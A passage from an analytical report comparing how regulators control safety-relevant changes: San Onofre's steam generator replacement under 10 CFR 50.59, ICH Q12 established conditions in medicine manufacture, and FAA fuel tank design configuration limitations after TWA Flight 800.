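Edison reasoned that the new generators would do the same job as the old ones, with better materials. It reported that ABAQUS and ANSYS had given results within 1 per cent of each other and of theoretical solutions in sample problems. It treated the switch between them as an adjustment to an existing method, which did not need NRC approval if the results were essentially the same. It also had precedent. Since 1989, 53 American plants had replaced their steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59, and only six had done so after a licence amendment.

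In June 2012, Friends of the Earth petitioned NRC to make Edison apply for a licence amendment, arguing that the company had broken the rule by installing the generators without one. It later asked NRC to suspend the plant's licences until the agency had amended them. When people took an early inspection report as clearing Edison, Friends of the Earth (2012) objected that the report's cover letter said determining compliance was not the inspection team's responsibility.

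The petitioners thought Edison had set out to avoid scrutiny. They quoted a specification requiring the supplier to provide an evaluation justifying replacement "without prior NRC approval". Fairewinds quoted a trade article that called replacement under 10 CFR 50.59 the project's "major premise" and said Edison wanted an "in-kind" design to achieve it. Some press and industry accounts went further and called the generators like-for-like replacements. Dapas and colleagues said this was wrong because "like-for-like" means identical in this context, and Edison had not treated the new generators as identical to the old ones.

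NRC saw nothing improper in designing a replacement to fit the rule. The guidance expressly allows an operator to redesign a change so that it can proceed without approval. NRC argued that a change that meets the criteria keeps the public adequately protected, and noted that it inspects changes whether or not they need an amendment. But designing to the criteria gives an operator a reason to keep the properties in the safety analysis report fixed and to change what the report describes in little detail. San Onofre's report had little detail about the components inside the steam generators because manufacturers generally treated their design criteria as proprietary.

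Edison also faced an allegation that it knew about the defects when it did its evaluation. NRC investigators examined whether an Edison employee had deliberately withheld information from inspectors, and closed the case in 2014 without substantiating the allegation.

In October of that year, the NRC Office of the Inspector General published a report that focused on the NRC's own work, starting with a 2009 inspection. A three-person team had reviewed Edison's paperwork for the Unit 2 generators as one of 35 items and reported no problems. The inspector responsible for the paperwork spent two or three days on it. He told the inquiry that he had started the inspection straight out of college and would have benefited from more training.

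The inquiry found at least 14 changes to calculation methods that appeared in the safety analysis report but were missing from Edison's screening. A senior inspector who examined the same list thought Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of its 41 computer codes. Two NRC specialists also criticised Edison's unsupported general statements, such as its claim that the new materials were a "vast improvement". One said Edison should have fully evaluated more of the physical changes. Under the guidance, a change counts as adverse and needs a full evaluation if engineers have to redo an analysis to show that equipment still meets its requirements.

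The switch to ABAQUS was also disputed. NRC's follow-up inspectors concluded that Edison had changed methods and recorded the wrong justification. They decided that the change would not have needed an amendment, because NRC had approved ABAQUS at other plants for "similar" applications. But the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. NRC's regional office defended the decision by citing a pipe analysis at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The acting head of NRC's reactor office said it was debatable whether this was the best example, though he also thought Edison might have been right to class the switch as minor.

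The Inspector General's inquiry concluded that there was "no assurance" that NRC had been right to say Edison did not need an amendment, but it did not conclude that Edison had needed one. NRC officials disagreed on the question. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have applied for an amendment because the design met the criterion for an increased likelihood of malfunction. The leader of the 2012 inspection team thought no amendment was necessary, but accepted that his team could have missed something. The acting head of the reactor office said he could not conclude either way without the missing evaluations.

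In its revised decision of October 2015, NRC rejected the petition. It said that ordering an amendment would be pointless now that the reactors had permanently closed, and it found that Edison's conclusion had been consistent with the rule. The second finding is less secure than it sounds, because it rests only on the records that NRC staff had checked. In 2014, NRC had told the Inspector General that it lacked the information to say whether Edison should have screened the 14 missing methods, and in the 2015 decision it said that further work to settle the matter was not warranted. NRC had good reason not to spend more inspection time on a closed plant, but its choice left that gap in the finding.

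### The rule, the paperwork and the vibration analysis

An error in the vibration analysis led to the tube damage. The NRC penalised Edison for failing to verify the design of the flow and vibration characteristics, and rated the violation as having low to moderate safety significance for Unit 3. Edison had breached the design-control requirement, not 10 CFR 50.59.

The whole industry shared part of the error. Designers had assumed that controlling sideways vibration would also control movement within the plane of the U, and no operator had reported a steam generator failing in this way before. The contact force between the tubes and the bars was a safety-relevant property, but design practice did not treat it as one for this purpose.

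The error in the flow model, FIT-III, is harder to excuse. According to NRC (2013), Edison's staff repeatedly questioned the model and its results during the design process but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi also did not rigorously evaluate all the concerns that its outside experts raised about the model. One NRC manager told the Inspector General's inquiry that Edison did not know about the error in the code and could not have predicted it. Both accounts can be true, since Edison's engineers could have doubted the results without knowing what was wrong with the program.

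A faulty analysis can lead an operator to conclude under 10 CFR 50.59 that a change needs no licence amendment. The operator uses its calculations of how the tubes will behave to judge whether a new generator makes a tube failure more likely. If these show a comfortable margin, the operator can honestly answer that the likelihood has not increased. The same NRC manager thought that, given what was known after the leak, Edison would have had to answer some of the screening questions differently.

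Dapas and colleagues conclude that the shortcomings in Edison's paperwork were tangential to the failure. That seems right for the missing computer codes, because explaining the switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS more fully would not have corrected FIT-III. The argument is weaker for the physical changes. A full evaluation of them would have required someone to write down why the new tube bundle was no more likely to fail, using flow results that colleagues had already questioned. The leader of the 2012 inspection team said his team thought Edison might have found the problem if it had checked the information it doubted.

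The rule also has a gap in how it protects methods of calculation. Its eighth criterion covers only methods that the safety analysis report describes. An NRC inspector found that the report did not describe the method used to model flow in the original generators, so, as he explained, Edison could not depart from it in the rule's sense. Changing one of the dozens of mechanical analysis codes listed in the report could trigger a review, but changing the flow model could not do so under this criterion, even though the tubes' safety depended on it.

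A more complete report would have narrowed this gap, but NRC had not been checking the reports closely. Its regional staff noticed that Edison had made many changes to the old generators over 25 years without recording them in the report. The NRC Office of the Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates from various operators and found that NRC staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. Two project managers described such reviews as a low priority.

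### Whether prior review would have caught the flaw

Some of the officials closest to the case thought a licence review would have stopped the design. The former head of NRC's regional office pointed to the void fraction, the share of the flow that is steam rather than liquid. Steam damps a tube's vibration less than liquid does. Edison's generators had an acceptance criterion of 95 per cent, and he said no other plant was above 90. He expected a reviewer to notice the outlier and ask about it. His former deputy said NRC would not have approved the design under any conditions.

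Others doubted that a review would have caught the problem. The deputy who held the regional post at the time of the inquiry said that NRC might well have accepted the model's output if Edison had named the model and reported the result. The acting head of the reactor office did not think a review would have caught the problem either. The official in charge of NRC's reactor programmes, who was more senior than both, said only that it could have.

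NRC's guidance supports those who doubt that a review would have caught the problem. Dapas and colleagues say that it was vague about how closely reviewers should examine vibration in steam generator tubes, and that even in 2015 the available tools did not fully address movement within the plane of the U-bend. A reviewer in 2008 would have had no previous failure to look for and no set limit on void fraction to enforce. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran an independent flow model and found inconsistencies with Edison's, but he was investigating a known failure, and nothing suggests that a routine review would have included such a model.

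Prior review would therefore probably not have identified the vibration mechanism. It was more likely to expose the unusual flow conditions, which might have led Mitsubishi to check its model or redesign the tube bundle. But Edison's engineers had already asked about the model and accepted the answers. NRC reviewers could have withheld approval until they were satisfied, though they would have known less about the design. The officials who were confident that NRC would have rejected the design were speaking after the tubes had failed.

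The former regional head wanted NRC to consider excluding some design changes from 10 CFR 50.59, and thought an amendment was worth the effort for a major part of the reactor's cooling system. The rule applies the same criteria to components of any size. The former head of the reactor office disagreed, noting that about 53 plants had replaced their generators under the rule without similar problems. A review of 12 years of inspections also found 138 mistakes in applying the rule, all of low safety significance.

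In 2015, Dapas and colleagues decided that the rule was adequate and planned no changes to it. They proposed better training for inspectors, clearer advice on documenting changes in method, and new guidance for reviewing steam generators. Under that guidance, a reviewer would first check whether a design was equivalent to one that had already worked, or a justified extrapolation from it. If it was neither, the reviewer would examine the calculations in detail. Limited data suggested that San Onofre's flow conditions were outside the range of successful experience, so a reviewer using this test might have singled out the generators for detailed review without knowing that tubes could vibrate in the plane of the U.

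## Medicine manufacture: listing the conditions whose change must be reported

Southern California Edison had to judge each change to its steam generators against general criteria. A medicine manufacturer can instead agree in advance with its regulator on a list of the properties of its manufacturing process whose change it must report. The method comes from *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12* (2019), published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines.

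A company that wants to sell a medicine submits a file describing how it makes and tests the product. Q12 divides the manufacturing part of this file into established conditions and supportive information. Established conditions are "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality", and a company that changes one must tell the regulator. Supportive information helps the regulator understand the process. The company can change what this information describes without telling the regulator, but must still assess and record the change in its own quality system, where inspectors may see it.

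These manufacturing controls are a safety mitigation because they protect patients from defective medicine. A patient cannot see that a tablet contains twice the intended dose, and a laboratory cannot check every tablet because the usual tests destroy the tablet, so the company controls the process as well as testing samples. Their safety function is to ensure that each dose contains the right amount of the right drug, without harmful contamination. ICH refers to "quality", which is broader than safety, so some established conditions mainly ensure that the medicine works.

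### From quality attribute to reporting category

Classification starts with the critical quality attributes, the properties of the medicine that must stay within limits for it to be safe and effective. For a tablet, one such attribute is how closely its drug content matches the label. A critical process parameter is a setting that affects such an attribute. Mixing time is one example, since mixing the powders too briefly leaves some tablets with more drug than others.

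The company uses its experiments and earlier experience to decide whether a parameter is critical. ICH asks the company to consider how severe the harm could be and whether it has studied a wide enough range to cover the variation it expects. All critical parameters normally become established conditions, and so does any other parameter "where an impact on product quality cannot be reasonably excluded".

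That last phrase means that the less a company knows about its process, the more conditions it must list. Under Q12, a company that has never studied how moisture affects its powder has to list moisture as an established condition. At San Onofre, by contrast, the rule on calculation methods did not protect the flow model because the safety analysis report left the model out. ICH also expects companies to describe their processes in as much detail as before, however few conditions they list.

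The company then makes a separate judgement about the risk of changing each condition, taking account of all its other controls. This determines the reporting category:

- **Prior approval:** the regulator must review and approve the change before the company makes it.
- **Notification:** the company tells the regulator within a set period before or after the change. ICH's examples divide this category into moderate and low.
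- **Not reported:** the property is not an established condition, so the company handles the change internally.

A change to a critical parameter can still require only a notification. For example, changing the mixing time is less risky if a later test would catch badly mixed powder.

### One mixing step under three approaches

ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12 Annexes* (2019) apply the method to invented examples. In one, a company mixes a powdered drug with three inactive powders before pressing them into tablets. Where the company tests how evenly the drug is mixed, it uses the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of drug content between samples divided by the average. This must be below 5 per cent. For a tablet meant to contain 10 mg of drug, the standard deviation must therefore be less than 0.5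 mg.

The example shows how the list changes with the company's knowledge and equipment. In the minimal approach, the company has studied little beyond its chosen settings. In the enhanced approach, it has run experiments over wider ranges. The performance-based approach builds on those experiments and adds an instrument that measures the mixture while the blender runs.

| Property | Minimal | Enhanced | Performance-based |
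|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of the drug | 20–50 micrometres; prior approval to widen | 5–200 micrometres; moderate notification to widen | 5–200 micrometres; moderate notification to widen |
| Moisture in the drug | Below 1.0%; moderate notification | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mixing principle | Diffusion; prior approval | Diffusion; prior approval | Diffusion; prior approval |
| Type of blender | V-shaped; moderate notification | V-shaped; low notification | Not reported |
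| Mixing speed | 20 rpm; moderate notification | 10–20 rpm; moderate notification to go outside | Typically 15 rpm; not reported |
| Mixing time | 20 minutes; moderate notification | 15–25 minutes; moderate notification to go outside | Typically 20 minutes; not reported |
| Method of testing evenness | Laboratory test; moderate notification | Not tested at this step | Online analyser; prior approval |
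| Limit on unevenness | Below 5%; moderate notification | Not tested at this step | Below 5%; moderate notification |

The enhanced approach differs from the minimal one mainly in what the company knows. Its experiments show that moisture does not affect the mixture within the range tested, so the company removes moisture from the list. They also show that the mixture stays even over a range of speeds and times, so the company can vary both within that range. The company drops the routine test of evenness because samples taken during development helped it better understand the risk that the powders would separate again.

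In the performance-based approach, a near-infrared analyser measures the mixture's evenness in real time and feeds the result back to the blender's controls. Blending speed and time are still critical process parameters because they affect the mixture, but they are no longer established conditions. The application gives their typical values as supportive information.

Suppose a batch of powder clumps and needs 27 minutes of mixing. Mixing it for that long departs from an established condition under both the minimal approach and the enhanced approach, whose range ends at 25 minutes. With the analyser, the blender can run until the mixture is even enough, and the company has nothing to report.

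The analyser is now an established condition. Replacing it with a method based on a different principle needs prior approval, whereas replacing the laboratory test in the minimal approach needs only a moderate notification. ICH does not explain the stricter category in its comments on the powder example, but its second example, an antibody grown in living cells, suggests a reason.

The temperature of the cell culture affects a sugar on the antibody, and this sugar is a critical quality attribute. The minimal approach allows 37–38°C and requires prior approval to change the range. The enhanced approach allows 36–39°C and requires a moderate notification to change it. In the performance-based approach, a computer adjusts the temperature using measurements of the product, so the company does not report changes to the setting. The company also stops testing for the sugar at the end of production,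 so no final test would reveal a mistake. ICH therefore requires prior approval for any change to how the product is measured during production.

Harrison's valve repairers had to keep to fixed settings because they could not measure flow. The drug company can measure the result, so it can relax its settings, but it then depends on the instrument. If the analyser drifted and read uneven powder as even, the feedback would stop the blender too early on batch after batch. Such drift would not affect a fixed blending time of 20 minutes. ICH tells companies to manage the risks of such instruments throughout the product's life and to monitor every property that could affect quality.

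Some changes must still be reported even when the manufacturer uses the analyser. Changing the mixing principle needs prior approval under all three approaches, and particle size remains an established condition. ICH gives no specific reason for keeping particle size on the list. One plausible reason is that it affects how powder scatters near-infrared light, which could distort the analyser's reading.

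Knowing more about a process does not always shorten its list of established conditions. In the antibody example, changing the test for microbes in the cell culture needs prior approval under every approach, because microbes that get in can multiply there. The microbe limit at a later purification step is treated less strictly, because the company tests for microbes again further on. Changing that limit needs only a low notification in the minimal approach, and the limit is not an established condition in the other two.

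### A faulty batch and a changed condition

An established condition specifies how the company must make every batch. If a batch doesn't meet the condition, ICH treats this as a deviation, which the company handles under good manufacturing practice, the rules for running a drug factory. Q12 doesn't add a requirement to file anything with the regulator, but other rules may still require a report, for instance if a defective batch has already reached pharmacies.

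In the US, manufacturing regulations require the company to record and justify any departure from its written production procedures. It must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or any batch that fails its specification, even if it has already distributed the batch. The investigation must cover other batches and products that the same fault may have affected, and the company must record the conclusions and follow-up in writing.

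Suppose the company using the minimal approach loses power, and its blender stops after 12 minutes instead of 20. Staff record the stoppage and set the batch aside. Investigators confirm the cause, test the powder for evenness and check whether the power cut interrupted other work. They must also consider whether the evenness test is enough, since the company has never studied a 12-minute mix. The quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, might then reject the powder, or allow further processing if the company's procedures and approval permit it. The company might also fit a backup power supply.

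Whatever happens to that batch, the established condition is still 20 minutes, and the next batch has to meet it. If the company wants to adopt 12 minutes instead, it is proposing a change. It would need data from more than one batch to show that 12 minutes is reliable across the normal variation in its powders, and it would have to send the regulator a moderate notification. A company that mixed every batch for 12 minutes and logged each one as a deviation would be making a change without reporting it.

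The choice of approach also affects what counts as a deviation. Under the online analyser approach, a 12-minute mix that reaches the required evenness does not breach an established condition. A 20-minute mix made while the analyser is broken breaches one, even if the powder is perfect, because the company has lost the evidence it relies on.

### Disputes over the draft

ICH published a draft of Q12 for comment in November 2017 and received more than 600 consolidated comments. In *ICH Q12* (2020), Zavialov, Thomas and colleagues describe the main disputes from the industry's side.

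The draft divided established conditions into explicit and implicit ones. A company would propose the explicit conditions and their reporting categories. Implicit conditions followed from a region's existing rules on changes, whether or not the company had named them. Many commenters thought the division was redundant and would lead to conflicting interpretations, and ICH removed both terms. The final version notes that regional law may already define some established conditions and that companies may be able to propose their own.

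The idea of an implicit condition is still used, but without the name. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, published *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guide to applying the guideline. Under this guide, if a company proposes no list, the established conditions are those that FDA would typically infer from its regulations and guidance. This default seems necessary, because a company could otherwise escape its reporting duties by not writing a list.

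A second argument concerned "key process parameters", settings that might not be directly linked to a critical quality attribute but needed tight control to keep the process consistent. The draft placed them between critical parameters and those that a company need not report. Zavialov and colleagues report the objections that no ICH guideline defined "process consistency" and that companies should use their own quality systems to manage changes that affected consistency but not quality.

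ICH kept the middle group but redefined it as the parameters whose effect on quality the company cannot reasonably exclude. The new wording is better for deciding what must stay fixed, because a consistent process can still produce bad tablets and some process variation does no harm. The final definition depends on the effect on the product and makes the company responsible for ruling that effect out.

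The draft also contained an opt-out for regions whose law did not accommodate established conditions. This alarmed drug companies, because ICH exists to have regulators follow the same guidelines. According to Zavialov and colleagues, a prominent motive in some regions was that regulators expected to lose fees if companies filed fewer changes. ICH replaced the opt-out with a recommendation that each regulator publish its plans for implementing Q12.

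### Pfizer's list for a cancer drug

FDA tried established conditions before ICH had finished the guideline. In November 2019 it approved a list of them for Pfizer's lung cancer tablet. Langer, Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe the work from Pfizer's side in *Case Study*. Pfizer used the term "key" at FDA's request, but defined it by a possible link to a critical quality attribute instead of by consistency. Langer and colleagues say that the list would have been the same without the term.

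The list removed 112 parameters from the reporting system. Of these, 65 were detailed settings for laboratory tests, 42 were settings for making the drug itself, and five were for manufacturing the tablets. For the laboratory tests, Pfizer kept the requirement for prior approval of changes to the measurement principle and the required performance, but left many of the detailed settings free to vary without reporting the change.

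Some of the 42 settings belonged to the last chemical step, where FDA's general guidance would have required prior approval for changes. Pfizer had varied them over wide ranges without finding an effect on any critical quality attribute or a point at which the process failed. Another eight settings were critical, but FDA agreed to a moderate notification for changes to them. Pfizer had argued that other controls, including tests on the finished drug substance, still reduced the risk, and that it could reprocess faulty material.

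Pfizer could not classify equipment by name alone. For example, a sieve used in making the tablets breaks up lumps without altering the size of the particles, so changing the size of its holes needs only a low notification. If the sieve had determined particle size, FDA's guidance would have required prior approval for the same change.

The case study is good evidence that a company can justify a shorter list to a regulator. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it counts the reports Pfizer would no longer have to make and does not follow the product through later changes. The freedom to make changes without reporting them also depends on Pfizer's quality system, since FDA will not review most of those changes in advance.

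FDA recognises this dependence. According to *ICH Q12*, a presentation by the FDA official Ramanadham, inspectors assess whether a factory manages change competently, but the agency does not expect them to review established conditions on site. FDA may revise a company's list of these conditions after an inspection finds violations.

### Legal standing in the US and the EU

Q12 calls established conditions legally binding, but FDA adopted the guideline in May 2021 as non-binding guidance. In the US, the duty to report changes comes from older federal regulations, which classify changes by risk without using the term "established condition". Q12 gives companies a way to agree with FDA on how those regulations apply to a particular product.

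Proposing a list is voluntary, and a company can do it for a single manufacturing step. If a step has five parameters and the company lists three, FDA expects the company to explain why it left out the other two. The company can also ask for a lighter reporting category than FDA's guidance recommends if it justifies the request.

The annexes match ICH's reporting categories to regional ones. The main US and EU equivalents are:

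| ICH category | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Prior approval supplement | Type II variation |
| Moderate notification | Supplement with a 30-day wait | Type IB variation |
| Low notification | Supplement with no wait, or annual report | Type IA variation |

When FDA adopted Q12, European regulators already accepted some of its tools but did not yet use established conditions, according to *FDA adopts ICH Q12*, a news report on a website about manufacturing practice. The EU has since revised its rules on variations, its term for changes to an approved medicine. The amended regulation has applied since 1 January 2025, and the European Commission's new Variations Guidelines took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*.

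The new Guidelines cover the product lifecycle management document, in which a company lists its established conditions and their reporting categories. Mondaq's *European Commission publishes new variation guidelines for medicines* notes that the previous edition, from 2013, did not mention this document.

EU law still does not define "established conditions". EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document*, issued in 2026, interprets the term as the legally binding parts of the application that are necessary to assure quality. A company that changes any of them must submit a variation in line with the Annex to the Guidelines. The EU now has a formal place for the list, but the concept depends on EMA's interpretation of the variation rules. The underlying US regulations do not define the term either, so the legal difference between the EU and the US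 is smaller than it was in 2021.

### Uptake

Few companies have used established conditions. Ramanadham counted 25 applications to FDA that proposed them, from the 2019 pilot and from 2021 to September 2023. Eighteen were for biological medicines, such as antibodies, and seven were for other new drugs. None were for generic medicines, although Q12 covers them. FDA had approved 14 of the 25 and had not refused any because of Q12. Some companies withdrew their proposed conditions when FDA asked for clarification.

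Adoption by regulators has also been slow. BioPharm International (2025) found that ICH's website listed only three countries as having completed implementation. It cited a 2023 industry survey of nine selected ICH members and 19 observers, in which no country had implemented established conditions. FDA had approved several lists by then, so that cannot be true of every ICH member.

The slow spread matters because many medicines come from factories that supply dozens of countries. Zavialov and colleagues give the example of a laboratory at the drug company GSK that wants to use a single test method for products containing 20 different active ingredients. The products are sold in 176 countries, and GSK would need 6,364 licences and at least ten years to introduce the method everywhere. Langer and colleagues warn that other regulators may still require reports of changes that Pfizer no longer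 has to report to the FDA. A factory that supplies the US and another country from the same production line may have to wait for the slower regulator or make two versions of the product.

Companies have been more willing to use another part of Q12, the change management protocol, according to an industry survey described by ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers. Under a protocol, the regulator approves a plan for a future change and the tests the change must pass. Regulators also use this approach for AI medical devices. A protocol is probably easier to agree on because the company has to justify only the changes it plans, whereas with a list of established conditions, it must also justify everything it leaves out.

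## Aircraft fuel tanks: naming the design features that must be preserved

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a 25-year-old Boeing 747, broke up shortly after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded. It could not be certain what ignited the vapour, but the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

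The accident led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to require lists of "critical design configuration control limitations". Each limitation names a feature of the fuel tank system that maintenance, repairs and modifications must preserve. A mechanic with such a list does not have to judge every change against general criteria, which is how Southern California Edison judged the changes to its steam generators.

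### Flight 800 and the 2001 reviews

The 747's fuel gauge used probes inside the tank, connected by wires to the rest of the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001), engineers had originally shown that a spark could jump across a probe only at a voltage well above any available on board, so the tank would be safe even if a power cable touched the gauge wiring.

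Tests after the accident showed that this held only for clean probes. Metal filings, steel wool or sulphide deposits in a probe's gaps lowered the necessary voltage to a level a short circuit could supply. Such contamination was plausible in service. On one working 747, inspectors removed eight probes and found corrosion and damaged wire insulation on six. The FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 747-100*, describes the most likely scenario as a hidden fault in the gauge inside the tank combined with an electrical fault outside the tank.

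In the 2001 rule, the FAA counted 16 fuel tank explosions across the transport fleet and over 40 orders it had issued to correct tank hazards. Regulators had assumed that the tanks' original protection would not degrade in service, so maintenance programmes had few specific instructions for preserving it.

The FAA therefore ordered a safety review under a regulation called SFAR 88. The review applied to manufacturers of large turbine-powered airliners and to companies with approved modifications that might affect the tanks. They had 18 months to show that their designs prevented ignition sources, develop any necessary design changes and write maintenance instructions. The rule covered about 7,000 US-registered aircraft.

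### How a feature gets on the list

The review starts from the assumption that the vapour in the tank is always flammable. Engineers then work through the ways each component could fail, including components outside the tank, and apply three tests:

- No single failure may create an ignition source, however unlikely the failure is.
- No single failure may do so in combination with a latent failure, one that nobody would notice in normal operation, unless the latent failure is "extremely remote". This means that it might happen only a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of that type.
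- No other combination may do so unless it is so unlikely that engineers do not expect it in the life of the whole fleet.

The second test is needed because averaging risk across hundreds of aircraft can hide the high risk on one that has a fault. If an aircraft has deposits on a probe, a single short circuit is enough to cause a spark on any flight until somebody cleans the probe.

A feature is a candidate for the list if the design passes only because of it. One example is the separation between the fuel gauge wiring and high-power cables, which prevents a short circuit from sending power into the tank, where a contaminated probe could produce a spark. A technician installing new equipment might tie its power cable to the nearest bundle of wires, not knowing that the bundle serves the fuel gauge. The equipment and the gauge would both work normally afterwards. The FAA reported that modifiers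 had inadvertently routed high-power wiring with gauge wiring.

If a feature could wear out, as when a protective sleeve chafes through, the manufacturer may also need to specify regular inspections. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives*, on later Boeing 737s, states that a critical design configuration control limitation "is not a periodic inspection". The limitation is meant to preserve the feature when somebody alters, repairs or maintains the aircraft.

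### Wires, lightning protection and component repairs

The fuel gauge wiring must stay separated from high-power circuits. A technician may otherwise route a new cable anywhere the aircraft's other wiring rules allow. Manufacturers must make the separation requirement visible in the aircraft, and the FAA suggests placing coloured tape at intervals along the critical wires. A technician can then check the route by eye without having read the failure analysis.

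A related entry in Boeing's document for older 737s, 28-AWL-31, covers the cushion clamps and Teflon sleeving on wire bundles attached to brackets mounted directly on the fuel tanks (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2020). The clamps and sleeving can keep wires from rubbing against metal and wearing through their insulation.

Another entry, 28-AWL-03, covers lightning protection for the gauge wiring. It sets a maximum electrical resistance around a loop of the protective circuit, because a corroded or loose connection could stop lightning current from flowing safely away. The fixed property is a performance limit, checked by measurement. The limit leaves open how a mechanic restores a poor connection, although the repair manual may specify a method. The entry had a repeat interval, so it is an inspection requirement rather than a configuration limitation, but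 Boeing lists both kinds together. In a 2008 directive, the FAA adopted a revision that changed the maximum resistance values and removed a 36,000-flight interval for repeating the task.

Repairs to fuel system components are harder to describe with a single measurement. The FAA's 2001 list of known problems includes fuel pumps returned from overhaul without their cooling tubes, and motor windings wrapped in a way that disabled the overheating protection. On a Lockheed L-1011, an electrical arc burned through a pump's housing into the fuel tank. The early investigation suggested that overhaul errors had defeated features meant to prevent this.

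For some components, the limitations fixed the whole repair procedure by citing a maintenance manual. ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, warned members in *Critical Design Configuration Control Limitations (CDCCL)* that the limitations cited manuals by number and revision. To comply, a shop had to use the cited edition, even if a newer one contained only a trivial correction. ARSA said the requirement was "creating havoc in the industry".

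The FAA later allowed more variation. ARSA lists an FAA approval that covers revised manuals and a letter to Boeing that clarifies the use of equivalent tools, equipment and materials. A shop could then use a different tool if the tool met the conditions for equivalence, but the repair still had to preserve the protective feature. Citing one edition of a manual was easy to enforce, but it fixed many incidental properties as well as the important ones.

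### Legal force and alternative methods of compliance

The limitations belong in the Airworthiness Limitations section of the aircraft's maintenance instructions. Most of a manufacturer's maintenance instructions are only recommended, but federal rule 14 CFR 91.403(c) makes this section mandatory. For aircraft already in service, the FAA also required operators to add the limitations to their maintenance programmes by issuing airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition.

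Under the 2001 rule, only the FAA engineering office responsible for an aircraft's design can approve an operator's revisions to the approved fuel tank instructions. The operator submits its request through its local FAA inspector, who may add comments before forwarding it to that office. One commenter doubted that local inspectors would have the expertise to judge alternatives, and the FAA replied that it did not intend them to evaluate technical design information.

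If a directive imposes the requirement, 14 CFR 39.19 allows anyone, including the operator, to propose an alternative method of compliance, which is a different way of correcting the unsafe condition. The proposal must describe the alternative actions and provide an acceptable level of safety. An operator normally sends it to its FAA inspector, who forwards it to the manager of the office named in the directive. The operator may use the alternative only after that manager approves it.

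The FAA had already approved alternative ways to protect fuel gauge wiring. Directives issued in 1998 and 1999 required operators of older 747s and 737s to shield the gauge wiring and separate it from other wires. Several manufacturers obtained approval to instead install transient suppressors, which serve the same safety function by blocking unwanted electrical power before it enters the tank. The FAA said it would no longer consider wire separation a critical design configuration item on aircraft with suppressors.

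The operator then depends on the suppressor, as the drug company in ICH's example depends on its analyser. A suppressor can fail without any sign in normal operation, so it typically needs scheduled checks. One commenter expected checks every 25,000 hours. In a 2008 directive for newer 737s, FAA ordered similar protection for another part of the fuel gauge and also required operators to add a new limitation to their maintenance documents.

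The safety review also became somewhat more flexible in 2002, when the FAA's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* let manufacturers show compliance through equivalent safety provisions, which the original regulation had not allowed.

### Objections to the cost and the length of the list

During the 2001 rulemaking, one commenter objected that "any information necessary" to maintain a design feature could include materials, dimensions and manufacturing processes, so manufacturers might have to disclose trade secrets. The commenter also saw no reason to list every feature of an approved pump, arguing that the approved parts list and maintenance manuals were enough to keep it airworthy.

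The FAA replied that the list needed only the information necessary for fuel tank safety, and that maintenance manuals already contained information manufacturers might consider proprietary. In principle, this answers the complaint about length, but someone still has to decide which features of the pump are necessary. If the early findings were right, the parts list would also not have been enough for the L-1011 pumps, because an approved pump can lose its protection during overhaul.

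Other commenters wanted FAA to use an existing system of mandatory maintenance tasks. FAA refused because those tasks did not cover design features such as wire separation or the material of a pump's impeller, the rotating part that moves the fuel. But after a commenter pointed out that warning labels might fall off or become unreadable, FAA removed the reference to placards and decals from the rule, while still requiring some visible means of identification.

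The largest dispute over cost was about which expenses to count. FAA had estimated about $16 million for the safety reviews and the resulting instructions. A commenter estimated $180–330 million, including $100–200 million for possible changes to the aircraft. FAA raised its estimate to $35.5 million but left out design changes, because it would calculate their cost when it proposed each directive. It separately estimated that operators would spend $126.6 million, in present value, to comply with the final rule.

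An owner of about 160 Boeing 727s estimated that modifications to its fleet alone could cost $17 million, and complained that the FAA had counted the safety benefits of such modifications but not their cost. The FAA's reply explained why it had postponed counting the costs, but did not address the benefits. This approach made sense for deciding on each directive, but readers of the 2001 rule could not see the likely cost of the whole programme.

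Another commenter thought the rule on latent failures could cost billions, because it read the rule as requiring each latent failure to have a probability below one in 10 million. Under that reading, a part that failed once in a billion hours would need inspection every 100 hours. The FAA said the commenter had misread the rule. It expected designers to add backup protection or a warning that exposed the failure, which would reduce the need for inspections.

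### Features the analysis did not identify

The list is most useful when a feature's purpose is not obvious, as with the gap between two wires. But it protects only features that somebody has recognised as relevant to an ignition source. For example, a modified Beech 400 business jet had polyurethane foam in parts of an auxiliary fuel tank to reduce the risk of an explosion if engine debris hit the tank. During refuelling in 1989, static electricity built up on the foam and ignited vapour in an adjacent area without foam. The repair included a more conductive foam. An engineer who thought of the foam only as protection would have had no reason to list its conductivity.

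The FAA recognised this problem when commenters proposed replacing the safety review with a checklist of known failures. It had published such a list in 1971, and many unforeseen failures had occurred since. Analysing how each part could fail should find more hazards than a checklist, but still depends on what analysts can imagine. One commenter worried that a manufacturer might be liable for omitting a feature because it "did not realize a supplementary function" of that feature. The FAA answered that fewer explosions would mean less liability, but this does not help a manufacturer find the missing feature.

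An aircraft manufacturer lists a feature after finding that it prevents ignition, so a gap in its analysis makes the list shorter. This is the opposite of ICH's guideline for medicines, under which gaps in a company's knowledge make its list longer. Changes to unlisted aircraft features must still meet the ordinary rules for repairs and modifications, but the mechanic gets no special warning.

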